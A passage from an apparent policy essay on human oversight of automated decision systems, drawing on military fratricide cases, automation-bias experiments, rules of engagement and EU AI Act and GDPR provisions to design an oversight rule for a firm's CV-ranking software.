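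According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons, the officer responsible for the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and neglected the particular threats in Iraq and the identification of false alarms. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

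Training made this crew act quickly and trust the machine, as the Army intended. The same behaviour would have saved their lives against a real anti-radiation missile.

The inquiry also listed causes other than training. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its parent unit, not that it was firing automatically. Better training might have saved the Tornado, but the crew would still have needed the nerve to wait while a missile seemed to be approaching, with little outside information to support that choice.

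On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The operating mode mattered much more in this case. In Scharre's account, the radar showed a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to a ready state. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, before the crew had decided to fire. The crew did not understand how the system ran, which shows that training in its operation matters as well.

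In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired at the radar. Nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, reviewed the whole campaign in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that Patriot had done well against ballistic missiles. It criticised the system's ability to identify friendly aircraft, its poor links with the rest of the air defence network, and its largely automatic operation, which relied on crews who had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every attack. With about 60 Patriot units in operation, one was likely to hit a friendly aircraft eventually, even if errors were very rare. The board recommended more involvement and control by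 operators, and said that this would require changes in software and displays as well as training.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for much of his career. After the shootdowns, an Army general asked him to find out why crews had trusted the system so uncritically. The general described the crews' job as nearly a full day of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley and his colleagues gave two reasons in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). The Army had automated one function after another without working out what was left for people to do, and it had then trained crews with set drills even though the remaining job needed judgment.

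Hawley later warned in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He recommended long, demanding practice in unfamiliar situations, which costs far more than a drill. For the recruiters, a drill would be moving ten candidates up and down a list, while the practice Hawley recommended would be working through a list in which some of the odd rankings are wrong and some are right, without knowing how many.

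### The Vincennes: correct data and a trained crew

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced combat system. The crew had prepared for the deployment. They were in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

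Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared what the crew had reported with what Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One operator also reported a military code associated with the F-14 fighter. That signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, where his equipment was still pointing.

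Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress and the early report of an F-14 had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to match the attack they expected, which he called "scenario fulfillment". The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat, but it was not flying towards his ship.

The system may share some of the blame. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma's *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters* (2001) points out that the number the ships' shared network used for the airliner changed. The network later gave the airliner's old number to an American aircraft that was descending far away, so anyone on the Vincennes who asked about that number would have received correct data about the wrong aircraft. This could explain some of the reports of a descent, and training the crew to stay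 calm would not have prevented that mistake.

On either account, the Vincennes crew believed its own wrong classification and overlooked data that contradicted it, whereas the Patriot crew in March 2003 believed a wrong classification by the computer. Training the Vincennes crew to distrust machines would not have helped and might have made things worse. A recruiter who has heard from a manager that a certain competitor's former employees are lazy could make the same kind of mistake by dismissing an accurate score as another software error.

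The Navy responded with TADMUS, a research programme on decisions under stress. One of its projects taught officers to question their own assessments. Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson describe the method in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (1998). An officer explains what an approaching aircraft is probably doing. The instructor then says that an infallible crystal ball has shown the explanation to be wrong, and asks what else could account for the same evidence. In simulated exercises, officers who had the training noticed more evidence against their first view and thought of more alternatives, though this does not prove that they would do so in combat. The exercise is cheap, and a firm could adapt it to reviewing job applications with few changes.

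### Experiments on people who check machines

Accidents provide a lot of information about single cases, but they cannot show what would have happened with different training. Researchers can test that in experiments, at least for simpler tasks.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the American directive, and Lauren Kahn studied general knowledge of AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Each participant decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn also measured each participant's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

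People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more background were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A firm that plans to meet its duties with a short course could therefore move its recruiters from mild distrust of AI to trusting it too much. But the experiment does not prove that a course would do this. Participants already had their knowledge of AI before the experiment, and people who had chosen to learn about AI may differ from the rest in other ways. They were also members of the public, with no training for the task beyond what the study gave them.

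A study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is much closer to the logistics firm's situation. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul, Ottla Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated.

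The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Human oversight did not prevent the discrimination, and the professionals' own biases still influenced the results when the system was fair. In interviews and workshops afterwards, professionals said they needed clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and many put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

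The participants had real experience of the work, so the study is strong evidence that professional experience alone does not make someone a good overseer. It did not test training in how to spot discrimination. A biased pattern is nearly impossible to see in one decision. If the software marks women down slightly, each low score may look reasonable, and a recruiter would have to compare many scores to find the problem. A recruiter trained to inspect individual CVs carefully may still miss it.

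In *Short-Form AI Literacy Intervention Does Not Reduce Over-Reliance on Incorrect ChatGPT Recommendations* (2025), Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru randomly assigned final-year school students to two groups, one of which read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. Both groups then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. Students who had read it also ignored more of the correct suggestions.

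The students had become more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. The limit on wrong changes in the firm's detection test is meant to catch this failure. The students were not professionals, and a short text is very weak training, but it resembles much of what employers buy as AI literacy.

Longer training does not guarantee that people will catch AI errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included the critical evaluation of AI output. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the doctors who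 received sound advice. The errors therefore lowered accuracy considerably despite the training. The trial cannot show how much the training helped, because every doctor had it.

Older laboratory work suggests a more promising approach, which is to let trainees experience the automation failing. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey taught 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Half of them experienced the aid failing during training, and the others only heard that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. They still did not check everything they should have, and 24 people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

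Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found a different limit in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow a wrong instruction from a computer, but no better at noticing a problem when the computer gave no warning. The recruiters face both situations. An application with a wrongly high score is at the top of the list, where someone will read it. But the software has put the forklift driver near the bottom without producing an alert, so a recruiter who has learned only to question the recommendations on screen will never see the driver's CV.

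The evidence therefore favours training with real failures over explanations of how AI works. The firm could use its detection test as a training exercise by telling recruiters after each application what they missed or changed wrongly. In some exercises, recruiters should start at the bottom of the ranking, and in others they should compare many candidates. No experiment described here tested this programme on recruiters, so the firm should measure their performance before and after the training and keep the exercises that improve it.

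### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks governments have expected too much of overseers from the start. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee public-sector algorithms. He argued that people cannot do what these policies require. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and can bring their own biases into the decision. He thinks such policies do harm because the promise of a human check makes it easier to introduce an algorithm that nobody should use, and lets its makers and the agency avoid responsibility for its faults.

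The Joint Research Centre's results and those of the Pakistani trial both fit the first part of this argument closely. The doctors in the trial had far more training than most overseers will get.

The best evidence on the other side comes from child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had other information about each family and were used to making the decision themselves.

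The study covered only one workplace, and the workers still followed some wrong scores. But it examined real decisions by experienced staff, while much of the research behind Green's claim gave people unfamiliar tasks. This evidence is enough to reject the claim that people can never do this work. Green's argument still supports the more modest conclusion that an organisation should not assume its own people can do it.

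In a different kind of reply, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues argue that oversight works only if overseers have the power to affect the outcome, adequate access to the relevant facts, control over their own behaviour, and the right intentions. On this view, many of the failures Green describes happen because overseers lacked those conditions. The reply is reasonable, but it also limits what training can do, because a course that helps a recruiter understand a score does not give the recruiter permission to change it.

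Green wants government agencies to have to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their planned form of oversight works before they begin. He does not propose removing people from decisions. The logistics firm could do something similar by running a trial on past applications with planted errors. If trained recruiters caught most of the errors, the firm would have a reason to rely on them to catch errors of that kind.

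If they did not, more training or a better screen might help. But perhaps no recruiter could catch the errors, whatever the firm taught them. Article 26(2) requires overseers with the "necessary" competence and has no exception for tasks nobody can do. The Act does not specify what follows, and no court has yet had to decide, but the most natural reading is that the firm should not use the system for that task.

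## Rules of engagement and civilian rules for stepping in

A trained recruiter who suspects a ranking is wrong still has to decide whether the suspicion is strong enough to act on. Soldiers make similar decisions with far more at stake. Armed forces guide those decisions with rules of engagement, which set out when, where and how a unit may use force.

The rules for real operations are usually secret, but public texts explain how they work. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for American military lawyers, reprints unclassified parts of the US standing rules of 2005, which were still current when the chapter came out. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), written by serving and retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, lists model rules that any country can adapt.

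### Law, doctrine and intent

Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law of war but can never permit what it forbids. The law allows some incidental harm to civilians, as long as it is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A government that wants to keep public support may forbid any attack in which its forces foresee such harm.

Doctrine, such as the targeting text the Pentagon approved in April 2026, describes how a force generally fights. A commander's intent is what the commander wants a particular operation to achieve, and subordinates follow it when the plan no longer fits the situation. The American chapter advises commanders to keep doctrine and tactics out of the rules of engagement and to explain their thinking in their orders and in person.

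A captain at a checkpoint has to apply the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent together. The law forbids shooting a driver who is surrendering. The rules of engagement determine whether the captain's soldiers may fire a warning shot at a car that does not stop. If the general wants the road open for aid lorries, the captain knows that closing it after every scare would defeat that purpose.

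### Asking for permission and withholding it

In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules of engagement, and commanders add measures for their own operations. Only the most senior levels can authorize a weapon or tactic that the standing rules reserve for their approval. Lower commanders can add restrictions, but they must notify the Secretary if they tighten rules the Secretary has approved.

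No set of rules covers every action, so commanders need a default for the rest. American commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted or reserved. Under Cole and colleagues' model, by contrast, a commander who finds no rule on an action must assume that it is prohibited, except in self-defence.

A commander who needs more latitude sends a formal request up the chain, explaining why the unit needs the new rule and what will happen without it. Intermediate headquarters can refuse it. Cole and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional naval force enforcing UN sanctions. A neighbouring country's warships are harassing the force and smugglers are using that country's waters, so the commander asks for permission to use force against interference and to enter those waters. The superior grants the first request but refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General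 is about to take diplomatic action. A ship's captain could not be expected to know that, which is a good reason to keep some decisions at a higher level.

Headquarters can also approve a rule but keep control of its use. In the same example, every ship may fire warning shots, but disabling fire, which leaves a ship afloat but unable to manoeuvre, needs the operation commander's approval. Under the handbook, such approval can cover a single case or a whole period, area or mission. Each new message repeats all the rules in force, so nobody has to piece them together from amendments.

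Self-defence is separate because a unit under attack cannot wait for headquarters to reply, and the law recognises a right to self-defence whatever the mission. The American rules give unit commanders the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. Limits on the use of force for a mission do not reduce that right, although a commander may restrict individual soldiers' self-defence within the unit. Other countries' rules differ on these points.

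This exception depends on someone correctly judging that an attack is coming. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 believed it was defending itself. Cole and colleagues list simple ways to learn more when time allows, such as a radio query, a warning, or a change of course to see whether the other ship or aircraft keeps following an attack path.

### How much evidence a shot requires

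Positive identification means establishing what a target is, to a required standard, before firing at it. Under the Sanremo menu, the authority that issues the rules can choose the standard. It can require someone to see the target, through binoculars if necessary. It can require a sighting plus other evidence, such as a heat image, intercepted signals or an aircraft's flight path, or accept a combination of instruments without a sighting. It can also forbid the use of information from a named source, which is useful when that source has been wrong before.

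Air defence units often have too little time to work through such a list for each aircraft, so a commander sets a general standard in advance, called the weapons control status. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper, describes it as one of the area air defence commander's tools, which the commander may delegate. Under the usual definitions, given in Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight*, a crew under weapons hold may fire only when under attack or on a formal order. Under weapons tight, it may fire at targets it has confirmed as hostile, and under weapons free, at any target it has not positively identified as friendly.

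| May the crew fire if the aircraft is... | Hold | Tight | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirmed as friendly? | No | No | No |
| unidentified? | Only on a formal order | No | Yes |
| confirmed as hostile? | Only on a formal order | Yes | Yes |
| attacking the unit? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Weapons tight and weapons free differ only in how they treat unidentified aircraft. A friendly pilot with a broken transponder is safe under weapons tight as long as nobody mistakes the aircraft for an enemy, but is a permitted target under weapons free. Weapons free therefore makes sense when nearly everything in the sky is hostile. It would have been very dangerous in Iraq in 2003, where friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missile attacks.

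The settings do not improve the evidence. Once the Patriot crew believed a missile was heading toward them, the last row of the table applied, and every setting would have allowed the shot.

### What the AI Act tells a recruiter

Article 26(1) requires the logistics firm to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use its ranking system according to the provider's instructions. The firm has to organise its work so that people follow those instructions, and just giving the recruiters a manual would probably not be enough.

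The provider's instructions can be very useful for known faults, such as misreading two-column CVs. But the provider writes them for all its customers and does not know how many people this firm can interview or how a week's delay would affect it. The instructions are more like the safety steps for a particular weapon, which American military lawyers put in a unit's operating procedures rather than in the rules of engagement.

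Article 26(5) covers faults in the system as a whole. In the version on the European Commission's page in May 2026, deployers must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so vague instructions make for a poor monitoring plan. Deployers must suspend the system and report the problem once they have "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may result in a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

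The threshold for suspending the system is low, because the firm does not need proof. But one badly ranked forklift driver will rarely justify suspending it, and the Act does not specify how many would. The Act also leaves the firm to decide how much doubt justifies changing a single ranking.

Suppose that checking an application takes five minutes, and that overlooking a good candidate adds five hours to the firm's recruiting. If the check always finds the error, it saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above one in 60. Counting the applicant's loss would lower that threshold. A recruiter should therefore check an application even when an error seems unlikely, but should require more evidence before changing the result, because adding someone to a fixed interview list takes a place from someone else.

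If time runs out before a recruiter has finished reviewing applications, the software's ranking stands unless the firm has decided otherwise. For example, a recruiter may still have 30 doubtful applications left when the interview list is due on Friday. In effect, the firm is at weapons free, since it rejects every low-ranked applicant whom nobody has positively identified as good. Leaving the ranking alone may feel cautious to the recruiter, but it has the same result for the applicant as a decision to reject.

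The Act also doesn't specify who may relax the firm's own procedures. A manager with 15 posts to fill before Christmas will be tempted to make an exception and drop the checks on low-ranked applications. Cole and colleagues say that commanders may narrow the rules they receive but may never authorise their forces to exceed them. In the firm, the same principle would let any manager add checks but would not let the manager who wants the posts filled remove them.

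### A one-page rule for the logistics firm

Soldiers receive a short summary of their rules on a card. The American chapter recommends everyday words, short direct sentences with one idea each, and a date on every card so that nobody uses an old one. The model cards in the Sanremo handbook begin by stating that nothing in the rules limits the soldier's right to self-defence. The closest equivalent for a recruiter is the right to open and read an application, which should never need permission.

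The figures below are illustrative, and the firm should adjust them after a trial.

**Checking ranked applications: warehouse and office posts**

*Version of 2 December 2027. Discard earlier versions.*

*Nothing in this rule limits your right to open and read any application.*

1. Before you fix the interview list, read these applications in full:
   - the 20 with the highest ranks;
   - all those of a type that the provider's instructions call unreliable;
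   - all those in the bottom half whose application form shows the licence and experience we advertised;
   - ten of the rest, chosen at random.
2. If the score missed or misread a fact, change the rank and write down the fact.
3. If a rank looks wrong and you cannot find the reason, ask a colleague to read the application without seeing the score. If you would both interview the applicant, add the applicant to the list. If you disagree, phone the applicant before you decide. Record the case as "unexplained".
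4. If time runs out, do not reject anyone whose check you have not finished. Add up to five of these applicants to the interview list. If there are more, postpone the interviews.
5. Stop using the ranking for a post if three applications show the same fault or three are unexplained. Stop at once if a score seems to depend on sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Continue with the unranked applications.
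6. Report the stop to the compliance officer the same day. By the end of the next working day, the officer decides whether to suspend the whole system and whom to notify. Until you have an answer, the ranking stays off.
7. Any manager may add a check. Only the compliance officer may remove one, in writing and with an end date.

The third group in item 1 works like a second means of identification. It relies on the boxes applicants tick on the form rather than on the software's reading of their CVs, so one extraction error cannot corrupt both. Item 4 adds interviews instead of replacing candidates. The firm may have to hold up to five more, but no applicant loses a place because a recruiter was short of time.

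### Testing the rule on an unexplained low rank

Suppose 120 people apply to be a warehouse supervisor, and software ranks them. One applicant has supervised a warehouse for nine years. The software reads her plain, single-column CV correctly but ranks her 94th. The screen shows a low score and no reason.

She is not in the top 20, and the provider's instructions contain no warning about CVs like hers. Without the third group in item 1, a recruiter would read her application only if it were in the random sample. If five other low-ranked applicants had CVs with unreliable layouts, that would leave 95 people for ten random places, and her chance would be about one in ten. The third group requires a recruiter to read her application, because her form shows the experience the firm advertised.

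The recruiter finds no missing fact, so item 2 does not help. A colleague reads the application without seeing the score and would also interview the applicant. The recruiter puts her on the list and records the case as unexplained.

Perhaps the software was right. She may have stated elsewhere on the form that she cannot work nights, and the recruiters may have missed it. In that case the firm has wasted an interview. But the software may instead be treating a career break as missing experience, which could disadvantage women who took time off to raise children. The interview would then give this applicant a fair chance but would not reveal the fault in the software.

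Two more unexplained cases for the same post would stop the ranking. They would not prove discrimination, but Article 26(5) applies once a firm has reason to consider that there may be a risk, and a firm with three such cases on record could hardly ignore that possibility. It should at least ask the provider what lowered the scores.

The test also shows a gap in item 5. If the other two cases occur in different posts, months apart, no recruiter will reach a count of three. The compliance officer should therefore count cases across all posts and compare the applicants involved.

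### Box-ticking

The main objection to such a rule is that it replaces judgment with paperwork. A recruiter can open 50 applications, look at each for ten seconds and truthfully record that they were all open on the screen. Recruiters may also learn which written reasons their manager accepts and stop changing ranks when their reason is harder to put into words. An applicant whose problem the rule does not cover could be worse off than with a conscientious recruiter and no rule.

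The American standing rules of engagement warn commanders that such rules "can never substitute for their sound judgment". The accompanying chapter adds that soldiers in a crisis will not have time to consult their rules-of-engagement cards, and it recommends exercises over classroom teaching. In one exercise, soldiers run a checkpoint while role players approach calmly and gradually become more agitated. In some versions the role players go no further than verbal abuse, so the soldiers also practise holding their fire.

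The usual reply to the objection is that rules of engagement permit force without requiring it. The rules on force in the Sanremo menu state what "is permitted" or "is prohibited". Planners of an attack work through the menu's checklist of up to ten questions, and a target that passes them all may be attacked but does not have to be. They must reconsider if circumstances change. A pilot with full permission to fire can still turn back if something looks wrong. The reply is less convincing for self-defence, since American unit commanders are obliged to defend their units, although they can choose how.

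This reply is only partly right for recruiters. Allowing soldiers to act without requiring them to works well when the main danger is that they will use too much force. The experiments on people who check machines point to the opposite danger, that overseers will do too little. In the Joint Research Centre's study, for example, professionals followed discriminatory advice they were free to reject. A rule that only permitted recruiters to step in would probably have changed very little.

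That is why the model rule makes reading compulsory but leaves the conclusion to the recruiter. No item requires a minimum number of changes, so a recruiter who reads all 50 applications and agrees with every score has complied. The firm can't tell whether recruiters did the reading by counting completed forms, but it can check by planting a few errors among the applications, as it does in the competence test.

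## Authority: who may overrule the system, and who may overrule the overseer

A recruiter can follow a good rule correctly and still not change who is invited. Suppose one of the logistics firm's recruiters finds the forklift driver with the two-column CV near the bottom of the list, moves the driver up to tenth place and records the reason. The depot manager then prints the software's original ranking and invites its top 20.

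Authority is the recognised power to make a decision that others in the organisation must act on. The recruiter lacked authority but had three things that resemble it. The recruiter had the technical ability to change the order of candidates, because the control for moving them worked, and had permission in the software, because the user account allowed the change. The recruiter also had responsibility, since the firm may well ask for an explanation of the rejection if the driver complains six months later.

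Any of these can exist without the others. An IT administrator may be able to reorder the list but have no authority to do so, while the head of recruitment can order a change without a login. According to Gaube and colleagues, the most dangerous combination is having the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do it. The recruiter in the example is in that position.

### Military authority, from command to abort

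Command authority is the lawful power that officers have over their subordinates because of their rank or assignment. It runs down the chain of command, which the June 2026 White House memorandum defines as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control to achieve a lawful objective. In the United States, the President and the defence secretary give a combatant commander full command of the forces in a region. The commander cannot delegate that full authority but may delegate narrower powers, such as directing a naval force for one operation. Whoever delegates a power remains responsible for how the subordinate uses it.

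Engagement authority is the power to decide that a unit will attack a particular target. In American air defence it belongs to the joint force commander, who can delegate it to subordinate commanders. It is separate from the weapons control settings, which set how sure a crew must be of an aircraft's identity before firing.

Close air support divides authority over a single attack among several people. The ground commander is responsible for the weapons used and delegates the power to clear their release to a joint terminal attack controller. The pilot is physically able to release them throughout but may not do so until the controller gives clearance. Under two of the three American types of control, every attack needs its own clearance. Under the third, the controller sets limits, such as an area and a time, and clears the aircraft for several attacks within them.

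*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) has useful terms for this difference, although it is about AI systems in general. A person is a gate if the process cannot produce a result without their contribution, and a switch if it runs by default but they can change or stop it. On a well-known scale of automation, the line falls between level 5, where the computer acts if a human approves, and level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto. These levels are only one step apart on the scale, but if the human falls asleep, the computer does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

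Under command by negation, a subordinate acts without asking permission and keeps the superior informed, and the superior steps in only to object. The US Navy uses this arrangement in carrier groups, which may face aircraft, ships and submarines at once, more than one officer can direct. Under the Navy's composite warfare commander concept, the group's commander assigns each kind of threat to a subordinate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cite this concept, along with the daily messages in which naval commanders set out their intentions, as an example of decentralised operations. The concept is a form of mission command, which they define as decentralised execution under "mission-type orders", meaning orders that state what to achieve and largely leave the method to the subordinate.

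Command by negation treats a superior's silence as consent, so it depends on the superior having a real chance to object. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had neither the time nor the communications to give a superior that chance, so a right to object would have made very little difference.

The April 2026 targeting doctrine describes a future in which software would take the subordinate's place. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. An admiral can stay silent partly because a naval subordinate has years of training, has read the commander's intentions and will answer for a mistake. A person monitoring software has none of those assurances and needs more information before letting an action go ahead.

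Armed forces usually let more people stop an attack than start one. The controller keeps the power to abort under all three types of control, even after clearing an aircraft for several attacks, and the pilot can break off too. The law of war also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The Department of Defense directive similarly requires an autonomous weapon to end an engagement or obtain further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. This imbalance makes sense when wrongly stopping does less harm than wrongly firing, but less so for a crew facing a real missile, because aborting an interception can also lead to deaths.

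Military authority belongs to a post, and a person has it only while holding that post. The directive, for example, identifies only by office the three officials who approve certain autonomous weapons before they are fielded: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets later change so much that it falls outside their approval.

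A superior can withdraw a delegated power, reserve certain decisions for a higher level or countermand a single order. An officer who countermands an order takes over the decision and answers for it. Subordinates must comply unless the new order is unlawful. A subordinate who is overruled on one target can still keep authority over the next.

The White House memorandum also addresses control from outside the chain of command. It requires officials to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that American personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The logistics firm has a milder version of this problem. If the provider updates the model overnight and the new version re-ranks the applicants for an open vacancy, it can undo a day's corrections without the firm's approval. The firm should therefore ask for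 a contract that requires notice of updates and preserves its recruiters' changes.

### Authority over what, and against whom

Article 26(2) requires the firm to give its overseers the "necessary" authority but does not specify what that authority covers or whom it binds. A recruiter might have power over one applicant's rank, the use of the ranking for one vacancy, or the whole system. The recruiter's decision might override only the software, or also a depot manager who prefers the software's list.

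Recital 91 helps with the first problem because it ties authority to what people need "to properly fulfil those tasks", which are following the instructions for use and carrying out oversight. Given the abilities listed in Article 14(4), someone at the firm must therefore have authority over individual rankings, and someone must be able to stop the software.

The person who can overrule the system's outputs and the person who can suspend the system do not have to be the same. The Act refers to "natural persons" in the plural, and Gaube and colleagues describe oversight that an organisation spreads across individuals and levels of its hierarchy. For example, a recruiter could have the final say on candidates' ranks while a compliance officer decides whether to suspend the system.

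The second problem is harder, and the best clue is Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, meaning the identification of people at a distance, for instance by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities can be exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. If a supervisor could confirm the match on behalf of a guard who doubts it, the second check would be pointless. In this rule, authority therefore has to include the power to disagree with a colleague, possibly a senior one. The Act has no equivalent rule for hiring, so this is only a hint about how the drafters used the word.

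### A test from data protection law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

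An employer could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "confirm" on every rejection. Europe's data protection authorities addressed this in their guidelines on automated decisions, finalised in February 2018, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the "authority and competence" to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

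The guidelines are more specific than Article 26(2) because they require the reviewer to have authority over the decision itself. A recruiter who can edit the ranking but cannot affect who gets an interview would not meet this requirement. The guidelines also expect the person with that authority to be the one who examines the case.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it calculates scores, but kept the weightings secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

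The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It also warned of a gap in protection, because if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender usually would not have one.

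The lender's staff presumably had the power to approve a loan despite a bad score, but that did not settle the matter. A firm whose job description gives recruiters full authority should therefore expect a court to look at how they use it. If the firm almost always invites only the software's top 20, the ranking may be the real decision.

The judgment does not fit the logistics firm perfectly, because the court was concerned about a gap between two companies, and that concern is much weaker when one company both runs the ranking software and rejects the applicant. High agreement with the ranking is also ambiguous, because recruiters who carefully check an accurate ranking can produce the same list of interviews as recruiters who accept it unchecked. Planting errors in the ranking would help to tell the two apart.

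Meeting the GDPR test also does not guarantee that a firm complies with the AI Act. Baum and Laux argue that the two laws call for different human roles. Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person within the decision (a gate), whereas human oversight under the AI Act is corrective (a switch). The firm's recruiters have both roles, since they choose whom to interview and are supposed to catch errors in the ranking they use. A recruiter could satisfy Article 22 by making a real decision on every applicant, yet rely too heavily on the scores to notice that many are wrong.

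Failing the GDPR test is more informative than passing it. If nobody who reviews the rankings can change the decision, the firm does not seem to have given its overseers the authority to override the software. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so a firm relying on it should check the current wording.

### The employer's right to give instructions

An employment contract normally lets the employer direct the work. Section 106 of Germany's Trade Regulation Act, for example, allows employers to decide the content, place and time of work at their reasonable discretion, within the limits of the contract, works agreements, collective agreements and statute. Other countries' rules differ, but an employee who ignores ordinary instructions is in a weak position almost anywhere.

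A manager can use this right to remove an overseer's authority without changing the job description. Instructions such as "check with me before you change anything", "no more than two changes per vacancy" or "use the ranking as it is until Christmas" might do this, though each sounds like routine management. A recruiter given the last instruction keeps the login, the training and the title of overseer, but no longer has any say over the ranking.

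The AI Act gives the recruiter no explicit right to ignore such an instruction. By contrast, Article 38(3) of the GDPR requires an organisation to ensure that its data protection officer receives no instructions on how to carry out the role. The drafters of the AI Act could have included the same rule for overseers but did not, which makes it difficult to argue that overseers are independent of their employer.

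A manager's instruction to follow the ranking can bind the recruiter, at least in practice, and still put the firm in breach of Article 26(2), because the firm must give its overseers authority and the manager is acting for the firm. In Germany the firm could prevent this by writing the recruiters' authority into a works agreement, which a depot manager could not cancel by email. A court might also treat Article 26(2) itself as a statutory limit on instructions, though no court has yet done so. Whether the firm may punish a recruiter who overrides the software anyway is a separate question.

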